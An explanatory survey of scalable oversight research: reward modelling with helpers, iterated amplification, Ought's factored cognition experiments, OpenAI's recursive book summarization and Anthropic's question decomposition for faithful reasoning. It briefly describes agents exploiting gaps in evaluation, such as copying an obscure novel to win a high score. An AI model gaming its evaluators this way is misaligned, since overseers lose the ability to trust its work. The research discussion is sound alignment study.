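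Leike and colleagues give the example of training an agent to write a fantasy novel. A person would take far too long to read a whole novel for every verdict. Helpers could instead summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose, and the person would use these reports to judge the novel. Each report is much shorter than a novel, and most educated people could write one, so people can train the helpers with ordinary feedback.

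Dividing the work would mean assigning the outline, chapters and scenes to different workers, then training a model on the novel they assembled. The result could be no better than what the workers put together. OpenAI later used a similar approach to summarize whole books. When only the evaluation is divided, the agent can write the novel however it can, and it may write a better one than its judges could. The method requires only that reports on separate aspects of a novel are enough to judge the whole, not that people can write good novels in pieces.

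But the agent will also exploit whatever the reports leave out. If no helper checks for plagiarism, an agent could earn a high score by copying a good but obscure novel. Leike and colleagues say the division has to be exhaustive, because training may push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. They suggest having one agent propose how to divide the evaluation and another point out what is missing. Omissions also make the answers worse in iterated amplification, but a model that only imitates those answers has no incentive to search for the gaps.

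The method also assumes that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that checking a bare yes-or-no answer can be as hard as finding it. So they would also ask the agent for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to write.

They compare the repeated use of helpers to logical formulas. Ordinary reward modelling resembles the formula ∃x φ(x), meaning that there is some x with the property φ. The agent proposes x and the person checks it. One helper makes it possible to handle formulas such as

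∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

For example, x might be a train timetable and y a breakdown, with φ(x, y) true if the timetable can cope with that breakdown. One agent proposes a timetable and a second picks a breakdown that might ruin it. The person only has to check that timetable against that breakdown, although the formula covers every possible breakdown. Adding more agents allows longer alternations of "there is" and "for every", which cover most statements mathematicians care about. In the timetable example, the method works only if the second agent can find a damaging breakdown when one exists and training has led it to report what it finds.

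*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) extends the assumption about evaluation to criticism, proposing that judging a critique is easier than writing one and that judging a critique of a critique is easier still. In experiments with people, these higher-order critiques led to more effective evaluation than direct assessment did, for similar effort. A critique can greatly shorten the judge's work, but it can only direct attention to problems the critic mentions.

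As the chain of agents grows, the person does less of the evaluation and relies more on helpers that earlier helpers trained. Leike and colleagues argue that if the first agent is aligned with the person's intentions and each step preserves that alignment, the last agent would be aligned too, much as in a proof by induction. They leave open whether small mistakes would grow or shrink from one step to the next.

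### Why build a tree and then discard it?

At the end of training, X answers σ¹³(1) in one call, and its internal computation need not resemble halving. Christiano and colleagues describe the decomposition as an artefact of training to be discarded. This has puzzled readers of Ought's work, which divides thinking into small steps so that people can see and approve each one. If the model then learns only from questions and answers, a few experts talking to each other normally could apparently supply the same data much more easily.

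That is largely right for questions that such a group can answer well. But the method is meant for questions that no group of people can answer reliably, where the combined system's answer may be the best label anyone can get. A group of experts would also have to answer every training question itself, while a model that has imitated a few thousand of H's decisions can then label millions of questions. And X learns the answers to subquestions as well as to the original question, so it retains much of the tree's content.

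Discarding the tree also makes X faster and lets it find better methods. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. In the example permutation, every number returns to its starting place after eight steps, so σ¹³ is the same as σ⁵. The halving rule never uses this shortcut, but someone who looks at the whole permutation can see it, and X could learn to use it.

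Sometimes a single call cannot replace the tree. Evans and colleagues point out that a small network cannot learn to multiply large numbers in one call, even from correct answers, and that compressing an exponentially large tree into one call is impossible in general. An approximation may be good enough, as in Go, where the networks were very strong without playing perfectly. Evans and colleagues also suggest that a model could answer directly when it can do so reliably and divide the question otherwise. Current models also write out their reasoning, which gives them more room to work in a single call.

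The larger problem is that people can no longer see the reasoning. They may have approved every step that led to the training answers, but they still don't know how X reaches its own answers or what it will do with unfamiliar questions. Proposed remedies include searching for inputs that make X misbehave and developing tools to inspect how it works internally. In the discussion of Christiano's 2017 post, one commenter doubted that a distillation step restricted enough to be trusted could compete with an unrestricted one. The commenter gave only a 10% chance that building a highly capable AI this way would take at most five times as long. Christiano had been more hopeful in 2017, when he put the chance that amplification could eventually train benign, state-of-the-art agents at "perhaps as high as 50%". Both figures were guesses made before current language models existed.

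Researchers have since tried both discarding the tree and keeping it. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a model subquestions as hints on problems it fails to solve, then trains it to answer without them. This resembles distillation, but it uses problems with known answers. In *D-CORE* (2026), a model divides requests that involve several software tools, solves the parts, and trains on the combined reasoning, so it learns to write out the subtasks as well as the result.

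*Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tree in use after training. Its agents learn when to give subtasks to new copies of themselves, and they can handle material too long for one copy to read and problems much harder than those in training. A person could in principle inspect the messages between the copies, which is impossible once a model has learned to produce the whole tree's answer directly. However, the copies have to be run every time the system is used. Keeping the tree also requires the model to be good at dividing tasks as well as solving them, and *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) found that dividing, solving and evaluating subtasks each need their own training signal.

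## Can people solve or check a problem when each sees only one piece?

In the 2018 test of iterated amplification, short hand-written programs divided every problem into pieces. The test therefore didn't show whether people can divide a problem themselves, or whether they can judge one piece without seeing the rest. Ought studied both questions in 2018 and 2019, using human participants and no machine learning.

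### Ten minutes per programmer

From September to November 2018, Ought ran a relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing code. One of the simpler puzzles is to find the number of ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The answer is 190,569,291, so a player needs both a clever way of counting and a program to carry it out.

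The first player received a puzzle, a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes, someone who had seen none of the earlier work took over the notes and the code. The relay ended when a player found the right answer, which the website can confirm. The organisers estimated that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a puzzle. Few players were likely to finish in one turn, so they had to leave notes and code that the next player could use.

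In total, 103 programmers spent 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four. One of the failed attempts came within 0.00000001 of the right answer. The success rate is low, but 48 hours is only 288 ten-minute turns, or about seven per puzzle, and 15 of the puzzles had at most five players. Many relays therefore stopped before using as much time as one person might have needed.

The longest relay had 41 players and took almost seven hours of work. The puzzle was to count the numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and in which neighbouring digits always differ by one. The players' code kept a record of which digits had appeared so far, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as absent. The players made a lot of progress, but that line was still there when the last of them stopped, and it is probably why they didn't solve the puzzle. Each new player had to trust the inherited code or spend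 most of a turn checking it.

A small test, counting only the ten-digit numbers, could have exposed the bug. Only 9876543210 qualifies, because the digits have to run down from 9 to 0. A program that doesn't record the first digit misses the 9, so it returns a count of zero. Anyone could run this test without understanding the rest of the code, but someone has to think of it first.

Ought reported that three habits seemed to help: writing such tests, spending part of each turn simplifying the notes and restating the problem for the next player, and keeping a list of tasks that showed which were ready to do and which were still too vague. One player recalled making the most progress when the notes included a clear next step, such as writing a fast check for whether a number is prime, which fits into ten minutes and requires no knowledge of the puzzle. On other turns, the player opened a ten-page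 document and spent the whole ten minutes reading. The good hand-offs were in effect self-contained subtasks, although the rules of the relay didn't require them.

The organisers concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone. They drew no stronger conclusion because they had no matched group of people solving the same puzzles by themselves, and most players had only a few turns to learn how to cooperate. Players also varied a lot in skill, and some could not have solved these puzzles even with unlimited time, so a relay may have failed because of its players rather than because the work was divided.

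The four successes are hard to interpret too. According to one second-hand account, relays tended to end when one strong programmer ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle in one turn. If so, the earlier players contributed little to some of the solutions.

### Reading questions in a tree

Relay players could all see the original problem, but the factored cognition hypothesis assumes that most workers can't. For a stricter test, Ought built a web app called Mosaic that shows each person a single workspace. Ought held seven one-hour sessions, each with 7 to 10 people from OpenAI and similar organisations. In most sessions, participants answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and usually had 90 seconds per workspace.

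A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when the participants divided it, so they finished only a few. Ought was still confident that the same people could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and more time per question. It found that the 90-second limit forced people to divide the work but also made them frantic, which may have made the questions unnecessarily hard. It was more hopeful about limiting the number of characters a workspace could receive and send, perhaps to 400.

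In March 2019 Ought switched from dividing tasks to dividing the evaluation of answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives as one reason that even moderately interesting tasks had required enormous trees of subtasks. In the new experiments, a judge chose between two answers to a question about a music review, such as what the critic thought of the album. The judge could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review, and one was trying to get a wrong answer accepted.

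The judge could ask the experts up to six questions. For each question, the experts gave two more answers, one honest and one misleading, and a different judge had to choose between them under the same limits. The experts could lie about anything except what the review said and where, so an honest expert could always point to a real quotation.

These trees also grew too large. In the worst case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions for more than two months without settling the original question. Ought had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people played to win. Instead, many participants found tricks that suited the rules of the game or the style of music reviews, and Ought decided that a few people would have to focus on strategy. It reported that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

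### Checking an argument one step at a time

In the next experiment, experts built the whole tree in advance, and the judges only had to check it. Ought published the results in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*.

An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it, for example "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or just as sure that it was false. Either way, the expert then made a case for it out of subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. The researchers prepared three versions of every tree:

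- At depth 0, judges saw the claim and nothing else.
- At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it.
- At depth 2, the claim rested on subclaims, and each subclaim had its own quotations for and against.

Judges never saw the review. At depth 2, some judges saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was, assuming every subclaim was true. Other judges saw a single subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely that subclaim was. Judges were not supposed to know about the other steps, but the pool of participants was small and many people judged several steps of the same tree. The researchers asked them to report when this happened and excluded the judgments it had affected.

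At least four people judged each step. The researchers took a chosen percentile of the judges' estimates and passed the step if that figure exceeded a chosen threshold. For example, if four judges say 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. The whole tree followed a weakest-link rule, which accepts the claim only if every step passes. This fits the idea that an argument is no better than its worst step, but it also means that one unlucky verdict can cause a true claim to be rejected, which is more likely in longer arguments.

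The analysis covered 2,722 judgments and 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. The researchers included depth 0 to check that people could not guess from the wording alone. They couldn't, and when asked for a plain true or false, participants were right about only 20 of the 51 claims originally collected.

Ought reported precision, the share of accepted claims that are true; recall, the share of true claims that the method accepts; and accuracy, the share of all claims that it sorts correctly. Ought cared most about precision because it considered accepting a false claim worse than rejecting a true one. The published counts for depths 0 and 1 include all 51 trees.

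| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Accuracy rises with depth, as the hypothesis would suggest. But someone who called every claim false would score 0.51, and judges at depth 2 accepted only one more true claim and one fewer false claim than judges at depth 1. Ought said its results don't show whether depths 1 and 2 really differ. Some depth-2 judges also had up to 600 characters to read, compared with 400 at depth 1.

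The larger problem is that the researchers chose the percentile and the threshold after seeing the judgments. For each depth, they picked the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. With 100 possible percentiles and 100 possible thresholds, they had 10,000 combinations to choose from, and a few are likely to suit any particular set of 49 trees by luck. At depth 0, for example, the judges were guessing, yet the best settings gave perfect precision and an accuracy of 0.55.

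For depth 2, the researchers chose the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%, so the most sceptical judge of each step more or less decided whether it passed. An average tree had about 32 judgments, and the method accepted it only if hardly any of them fell below 23%. With the median judgment and a threshold of 75%, accuracy would have dropped to 0.55, the same as at depth 0. It would be fairer to choose the settings on one set of trees and test them on another.

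Ought also made a comparison that depends less on finding the best settings. It took the 25th percentile of the judgments on each step and looked for steps where this fell below 25%. Nine of the 25 trees for false claims had such a step, compared with one of the 24 trees for true claims. If true and false trees were equally likely to contain one, a gap this large would appear in only about one in a hundred experiments. So people who saw a single step could sometimes tell that it was bad, but they missed most of the bad arguments, because 16 of the false trees had no such step.

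Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and their average estimate was usually above 50% even for false claims. The more sceptical settings worked better because a simple average would have accepted more false claims.

### What would not fit in a quotation

To find out why the method made mistakes, Ought examined the trees that the method misjudged when using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. With these settings, the method accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones.

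One false claim was, in simplified form, "the film features a group of high-school activists". The quotations "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats" supported it. The critic was using "kids" and "brats" as insults for immature people in their twenties. Someone who read the whole review could work this out from scattered remarks, including one that showed a member of the group had graduated from college. But a rebuttal could quote at most 200 of the review's roughly 5,000 characters, and a quotation about one graduate doesn't show how old the others are.

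Ought's analysis describes claims of this type as more than 60% likely given the supporting quotations, but less than 10% likely given the whole review. The rebuttal therefore had to move the judge from odds of about 3 to 2 in favour to about 9 to 1 against, a shift by a factor of roughly 13.5. If each hint in the review halves the odds, the rebuttal needs four hints. With room for only one, it leaves the judge at 43%, so the tree would not refute the claim even if every judge reasoned perfectly from the text on the screen.

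Another false claim was that a critic was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the critic discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Together they seem to support the claim, but the critic was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Nothing in the subclaims connected the excitement to the politics, and judges overlooked the gap. The second expert could see it but could not point it out, because no quotation can show that something is missing. Ought found overlooked gaps like this in eight of the nine false claims that passed.

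The rule that rebuttals had to be quotations was partly to blame. Ought suggested letting the second expert make claims too. For example, "One of them has finished college, and the critic calls them kids because they are immature" fits easily into 200 characters. The judge would have to trust that sentence or pass it to someone else to check against the review, so the tree would grow.

Some of the rejected true claims raise a more serious difficulty, which is that a critic can convey that a film is good without saying so. One passage does this by describing at length how the heroine puts up with a racist at work, a driver who fills the street with smoke, and a stranger who spoils the plot of the book she is reading. No single sentence reveals much about the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole is positive. Ambiguous or indirect evidence contributed to six of the 12 rejections. Ought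 had not tried larger trees but expected them to handle such passages.

However, mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of the 12 rejections. Better quality control might have prevented many of these without any change to the method.

### How much small trees can show

Ought planned to use larger trees and longer texts, but it ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and went on to build Elicit, which began as a tool for forecasters. Wei Dai later commented on Evans (2020), *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, that the results so far did "not seem very conclusive", and asked whether there would be more. In 2022 Ought's chief operating officer, writing as jungofthewon, was not sure whether anyone outside Elicit was still researching the subject.

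The experiments therefore stayed far below the scale the hypothesis is about. In Ought's thought experiment, even a single level of assistants supplies 25 hours of work on one question. The entire relay used 48 hours on 40 puzzles, and the depth-2 claim trees averaged 4.2 steps.

A clear success at this size would have been encouraging, because larger trees could presumably do at least as well. Failure is harder to interpret, because supporters can always reply that the tree was too small or that the workers had too little practice. Both replies are reasonable for these experiments, but supporters could also make them after almost any failed experiment that a small organisation could afford. Tests on people can therefore support the hypothesis much more easily than they can refute it.

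The claim trees also tested less than the relay did. Experts who had read the entire review chose the claims and divided the arguments, so the judges only had to check a decomposition that someone else had found. This tests only the weak form of the hypothesis, and iterated amplification needs more than the weak form. The experts were also Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment, and they were told to choose claims that a two-level tree would support best. The results were mixed even under these favourable conditions.

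### When a designer divides the work

Outside AI research, people divide intellectual work into small pieces mainly to finish it faster or to let more people work on it. In microtask programming, for example, each developer spends a few minutes on one small part of a program without having to learn how the rest works. Aghayi and LaToza compared this with ordinary programming in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*. The relay had no such controlled comparison.

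The researchers randomly assigned 14 developers to work alone with their usual tools and another 14 to work in two crowds of seven. Everyone had 205 minutes to work on the same program, the part of an online shop that runs on a server, and received descriptions of the same nine components.

Developers in a crowd received microtasks at random and had 15 minutes for each. In a typical microtask, a developer saw one function, a small unit of a program, and a description of what it should do. The developer picked one behaviour that was still missing, wrote a test for it and then wrote the code. In other microtasks, developers reviewed someone else's contribution and accepted or rejected it. Afterwards, the researchers ran hidden tests for 39 behaviours that the finished program should have.

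| | Working alone | Crowd of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviours working at the end, out of 39 | 5.28 | 29.5 |
| Behaviours per developer per hour | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Minutes until a developer's first line of code | 52 | 39 |
| Minutes until a developer's first finished task | 164 | 44 |
| Code quality, rated from 1 to 5 | 3.3 | 3.7 |

A crowd produced more than five times as much working software as one person in the same time, though each member was about 25% less productive. That is a small loss compared with the Mosaic sessions, where dividing a ten-minute question made it take an hour or more. The difference in quality was not statistically significant, and the four reviewers had only two crowd-written programs to rate. The time until the first finished task exaggerates the advantage of microtasks, because the first microtask averaged seven lines of code and the first ordinary task averaged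 51. The time until the first line of code is a fairer comparison.

Only 54% of the code that crowd members submitted remained at the end, because others had rewritten or deleted the rest. Some of this was wasted effort, but the rewriting also shows that errors did not simply pass from one worker to the next, as the bug did in the 41-player relay. Crowd members had to write tests, and 89 of their 224 reviews rejected the work. Of the developers who worked alone, only one wrote any tests.

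The study compares seven people with one, so it doesn't show whether a crowd would do better than seven colleagues working together in the usual way. The crowds also used different tools and had a public leaderboard, which some of them found motivating. Any of these differences could have affected the results.

For the factored cognition hypothesis, the most important limitation is that Aghayi and LaToza did the hardest part of the division themselves. They decided which components the program needed and described each one in detail, and they didn't count the time this took. *Can Microtask Programming Work in Industry?* (2020) gives some idea of how much work this takes. It describes a project at the Japanese company NTT to build a web application from microtasks, for which designers had to break the usual specifications down into much finer ones. One designer and one engineer spent two weeks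 on the design, and then six workers built the application in four weeks. The two weeks included design work that any project needs, so it's unknown how much extra time the division took.

The same limitation applies to most crowdsourcing, in which an organiser gives small jobs to many people, usually online. In *Break It Down* (2015), Cheng, Teevan and colleagues split arithmetic, sorting and transcription into microtasks. People took longer overall but produced better work, and interruptions may have disturbed them less, so working in small pieces need not lower quality. But it is obvious how to divide a column of figures or a recording, and the researchers had divided the tasks before anyone started.

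A crowdsourcing project normally has a designer who understands the whole task, chooses the pieces and decides how to combine them. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) reviews 107 papers on crowdsourcing and on chains of language models, and organises them around the designer's choices, such as giving several workers the same job to get more varied answers. In factored cognition, workers who each see very little have to divide the task themselves. Crowd workers also often know what the larger project is. For example, members of Aghayi and LaToza's crowds began by reading a summary of the project and a list of its components, and could ask each other questions.

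Crowdsourcing therefore supports the claim that people can do skilled work in small pieces once someone has found good pieces, but it is much weaker evidence that a tree of workers could find them. It has worked least well where the pieces depend heavily on one another, as in fiction, where a change to one scene may require changes throughout the plot. In one study, crowds wrote better short stories when workers repeatedly chose a goal for improving the story and divided that goal into specific edits than when they only revised one another's drafts in turn.

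## What happened when a model was trained this way to summarize whole books?

OpenAI ran the first large test on a realistic task in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). The team trained GPT-3, an early large language model, to summarize whole books, mostly novels, using judgments from people who had not read the books.

GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, while the training books averaged more than 100,000 words. The people who supervised it, whom the paper calls labelers, needed over 12 hours to read a whole book.

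### A tree built by a program

A short program, rather than the labelers or the model, divides each book into passages of about 600 tokens, at chapter or paragraph breaks where possible. The model summarizes each passage, then summarizes groups of those summaries, and repeats this until one summary covers the whole book.

| Level | Tasks in a typical book | What the model summarizes | Longest summary allowed |
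|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (leaves) | About 200 | About 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens |
| 1 | About 20 | 10 to 13 summaries from level 0 | 192 tokens |
| 2 | About 3 | Up to 8 summaries from level 1 | 384 tokens |
| 3 (root) | 1 | The summaries from level 2 | 384 tokens |

A passage from the middle of a book may make little sense alone, so the model's input also includes as many earlier summaries from the same level as will fit. For example, when the model summarizes pages 5 and 6, its input contains those pages and summaries of the pages before them.

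Wu and colleagues describe this as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed way of dividing the task. Unlike the workers in Ought's trees, the model cannot ask sub-questions, so if chapter 10 mentions a character whom the earlier summaries left out, it cannot look up who that is.

### Training from the leaves up

Labelers first wrote demonstrations, then compared pairs of the model's summaries to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. On the first leaves of each book, a small version of GPT-3 did significantly better with 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons than with 20,000 demonstrations. Each comparison also took about a third as long to collect as a demonstration.

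The model was rewarded for each summary separately, and the quality of the final summary did not affect the rewards for the summaries below it. Labelers judged each summary only against the text the model was given, which consisted of other summaries at every level above the leaves. If a leaf summary wrongly reported a death, a higher summary that repeated the mistake could still get a top score. Wu and colleagues would have preferred labelers to judge each summary against the book itself, using the lower summaries as an aid. They started with the simpler method because GPT-3 could process so little text at once and because judging against the book would have been harder for labelers.

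Above the leaf level, the model summarizes its own earlier summaries, which change during training. Suppose it learns the level-1 task from leaf summaries that list every event in short, flat sentences. If more training then teaches it to write leaf summaries with fewer events and more about motives, at level 1 it must summarize a kind of text it has never practised on, even though the books are the same. Wu and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift. It is worse higher in the tree and later in the book, where the inputs depend on more of the model's earlier output.

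They therefore began with the leaves, whose main input is the book itself. Early rounds used only the first 10 to 13 leaves of each book. Once those summaries looked reasonable, they added the level-1 task directly above the leaves, and later the rest of the tree. They did not measure the shift systematically, but extra training on leaves generally improved the ratings at level 1.

The first leaves and the task above them form the "first subtree," which covers about a twentieth of a book. A model trained only on first subtrees summarized whole books about as well as one trained on full trees, even though labelers had not judged any of the upper levels. This is encouraging because the method is meant for tasks whose upper levels are hard to judge. But every task in this tree is to shorten a text. The subtasks in the transit example differ more from each other, so skill at comparing timetables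 might not carry over to estimating the cost of a tunnel.

Training on full trees gave disappointing results. The last full-tree version of the largest model was noticeably worse than the one before it, and the researchers could not explain the decline or rule out a bug. They found that labelers agreed less with one another when working from less coherent summaries. The training signal may therefore be least reliable near the top of the tree.

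### Ratings from people who had read the books

To test the models, the researchers chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the book website Goodreads. None of them were in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book, wrote a summary, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The reading alone must have taken nearly 1,000 hours.

Reinforcement learning produced significantly better summaries than imitation alone for the larger model, which had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The improvement was smaller for a model with 6 billion parameters. On average, all the models did much worse than people. Over 15% of the best model's summaries scored 5, and over 5% scored 6. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) describes a score of 6 as similar to the average human-written summary.

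Ratings for whole-book summaries were also lower than those for any individual task in the tree. The model could do each step fairly well and still summarize the book poorly, because mistakes from every level end up in the final summary.

Without decomposition, each data point would have taken labelers over 50 times as long to produce. Reading a book and writing a summary took a labeler more than 13 hours, while writing one summary in the tree took at most about 15 minutes. In the time labelers spent producing 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons, they could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books.

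This comparison is somewhat biased toward the tree, since a judgment about one passage is less informative than a judgment about a whole book. Someone who has read a book could also write or compare several summaries of it, though the researchers found it hard to get people to write several distinct ones. Still, a task in the tree takes about the same time regardless of the book's length.

### Listing the events and missing the story

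The summaries often read like lists of events. Labelers complained most about summaries that confused characters, and next about summaries that missed the "essence" of the story. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

Some of these mistakes probably came from GPT-3's limited ability, but chunking directly caused others. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is a request to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal.

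A tree can also lose the point of a story even when every summary is reasonable. Suppose a novel contains 40 small signs that a wife is coming to resent her husband, each in a different passage. If each sign has a 10% chance of getting into its passage's summary, about four will. Those four are spread over some 20 tasks at level 1, so most likely no task contains two of them. A single cold remark looks unimportant, so the next round of shortening will probably remove it. The final summary then reports what the couple did but not that their marriage was failing.

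Rewarding each summary separately makes this worse. Labelers had instructions to penalize unimportant details, and a labeler who sees only one passage has no reason to think the cold remark matters. Since the final summary does not affect the rewards for the leaves, training never teaches the model which details will turn out to be important. Clues in mystery novels are easy to lose for the same reason.

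In a small side experiment, telling the model what to look for helped. Wu and colleagues added a question about the book or film to every task in the tree. The final output correctly answered 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. However, the whole tree has to run again for each question, and someone has to know what to ask.

### When a model can read the whole book

Wu and colleagues did not distil the tree into a single model that goes straight from book to summary, partly because such a model would have needed to read far more text at once. By 2025 some models could take in a million tokens, enough for nearly any novel, so a tree is no longer needed to fit a book into a model's input. It might still produce a better summary.

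Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate three ways in which dividing a text can lower quality. The share of quality that remains is

ρ = ρ_task × ρ_agg × ρ_model

Here ρ_task is the share of the ideal quality that the best possible merging could achieve with perfect answers about every chunk. The other two factors reflect imperfect merging (ρ_agg) and mistakes within chunks (ρ_model). If each factor is 0.9, the result keeps 73% of the ideal quality. Reading everything at once is better only if it keeps more than 73%.

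Some tasks can be divided without losing anything. For example, the second-smallest number in a long list can be found by splitting the list among workers and having each return the two smallest numbers in its part. There is no similar rule for what to keep from a chapter of a novel, so ρ_task is likely to be lower for summarizing novels.

A single model's performance also declines as its input grows. If this decline accelerates with length while the losses from dividing the text grow only in proportion to length, dividing works better beyond some length. The researchers found an accelerating decline in models from 2024, and weaker models working on chunks sometimes beat GPT-4o reading everything at once. The length beyond which dividing works better should increase as models get better at using long inputs.

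*Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) compared summarizing books in a single pass with merging summaries in a tree. It tested Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, on 194 recent books, and also tried giving the model key sentences from the book at each merging step. The first two columns below are automatic scores out of 100, and the last comes from checking the summaries of one novel by hand.

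| Method, using the larger Llama model | Match with facts in an expert's summary | Consistency with the book | Claims fully correct, one novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 35.2 | 57.9 | 60.0% |
| Merging summaries | 42.2 | 57.8 | 59.1% |
| Merging with sentences from the book | 45.6 | 58.5 | 72.7% |

Merging captured more of what the expert thought important but was no more faithful to the book. The single pass was at a slight disadvantage because the books averaged 133,000 tokens and the model could read only 128,000, so it missed the end of some. The extra sentences seem to improve faithfulness, presumably because seeing the original wording lets the model correct a bad summary, but one novel is very little evidence.

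*NexusSum* (Kim and Kim, 2025) found a larger advantage for summarizing in chunks. On film scripts short enough to read in one pass, its system scored 65.7 for similarity to a reference summary, up from 54.8. Summarizing in chunks accounted for 4.9 of those 10.9 points, and the rest came from rewriting dialogue as prose and controlling the summary's length. A summary can resemble the reference and still contain false statements, so the higher score is weak evidence of faithfulness.

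There is less evidence on coherence. For *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had people mark confusing parts of GPT-4's summaries of 100 new books. People marked 353 parts when the model merged summaries in a tree and 840 when it kept updating one running summary, though the running summaries were more detailed. The most common problem with both methods was missing information, such as who a character was. GPT-4 could not process a whole book at once at the time, so the study could not compare either method with single-pass summaries.

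*Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared single-pass model summaries of 150 novels with human ones by matching each sentence to the chapters it described. Given the full text, nine models left out 27% of chapters on average, while Wikipedia's plot summaries left out 22%. GPT 5.4 left out only 17%, even counting summaries it wrote from the title alone. Most models gave too much weight to endings, and more so when they had the full text, whereas the 2021 model had given too much weight to early material.

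Famous books are a poor test because models can often summarize them without being given the text. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026), Fu, Conde and colleagues asked two models to summarize 25 classics with and without the text. Having the text usually helped. But for *The Count of Monte Cristo*, which is nearly half a million words long, the summaries written from memory were often rated more complete, though the same two models did the rating.

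A model that can read a whole book at once may still understand it poorly. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (2026) found that none of seven leading models kept a stable understanding of novels beyond 64,000 tokens. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), human summaries beat those of five models in 66% to 90% of comparisons, on material that included very long documents. Neither result shows that a tree of smaller summaries would do better, and newer models may have narrowed the gap. Models no longer need decomposition to summarize a book, but it can still improve the summary when a model handles long texts poorly.

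### Checking a summary without reading the book

A person judging a single-pass summary still has to spend 12 hours reading the book. Decomposition can help them judge the summary even if the model didn't use it to write the summary.

One approach is to divide the summary instead of the book. *FABLES* (2024) split summaries of new novels into separate claims and had people judge each one. This makes judgments more precise, but Ou and Lapata cite figures of $200 to $250 and ten hours of work per book for this kind of checking, not counting time spent reading the book.

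A model can do some of the checking. Hicke and colleagues used one to match summary sentences to chapters. They showed it one chapter at a time because giving it the whole novel risked the failures they were studying.

Dividing the check works best for claims that a single passage can settle, such as that a character dies in a fire. It works less well for a claim that a character never forgives her brother, because the evidence could be anywhere in the book. Finding the errors in *LongNovel* (2026), a test of spotting mistakes in summaries of novels, also requires comparing distant chapters. Omissions are even harder to catch, since there is no claim to check. In *FABLES*, annotators commented on omissions and misplaced emphasis separately from their judgments of single claims.

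A tree of summaries lets a person trace a fact in the final summary down to the passage it came from. A model that reads the whole book could cite passages instead, although Ou and Lapata found that their models struggled to cite accurately. Tracing is reliable only if it reaches the book's own text. In the *Pride and Prejudice* example, the dance became a proposal in the first summary, so someone who compared only the higher summaries would miss the error.

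Another option is to build a tree of what a good summary should contain. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, Lee, Deng and colleagues arranged a book's key information in three levels, from general to detailed, and tested how faithfully models recalled each level. Their automatic scores agreed with expert judgments more than 90% of the time. Such a tree can reveal omissions that checking a summary's claims would miss, but only if whoever builds it has recognised what matters in the book.

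## Do language models give the same answers when a question is split up?

A novel has no single correct summary, so it is hard to measure how much dividing the work lowers the quality. The effect is easier to measure on questions with known answers. Researchers can ask a model the whole question, ask it the parts separately, and compare the results.

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, did this at Anthropic with 1,200 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, elementary science and common misconceptions. One example asks whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. The model reasoned in one of three ways:

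- In chain of thought, it wrote out its reasoning step by step and then answered.
- In chain-of-thought decomposition, it wrote subquestions and answered them one after another, all in one context. It asked when each band formed, answered 1996 and 2004, and concluded that The Shins came first.
- In factored decomposition, a separate call to the model answered each subquestion without seeing the original question. If a subquestion depended on an earlier answer, the model filled that answer in before asking it. A final call received the original question with all the subquestions and their answers.

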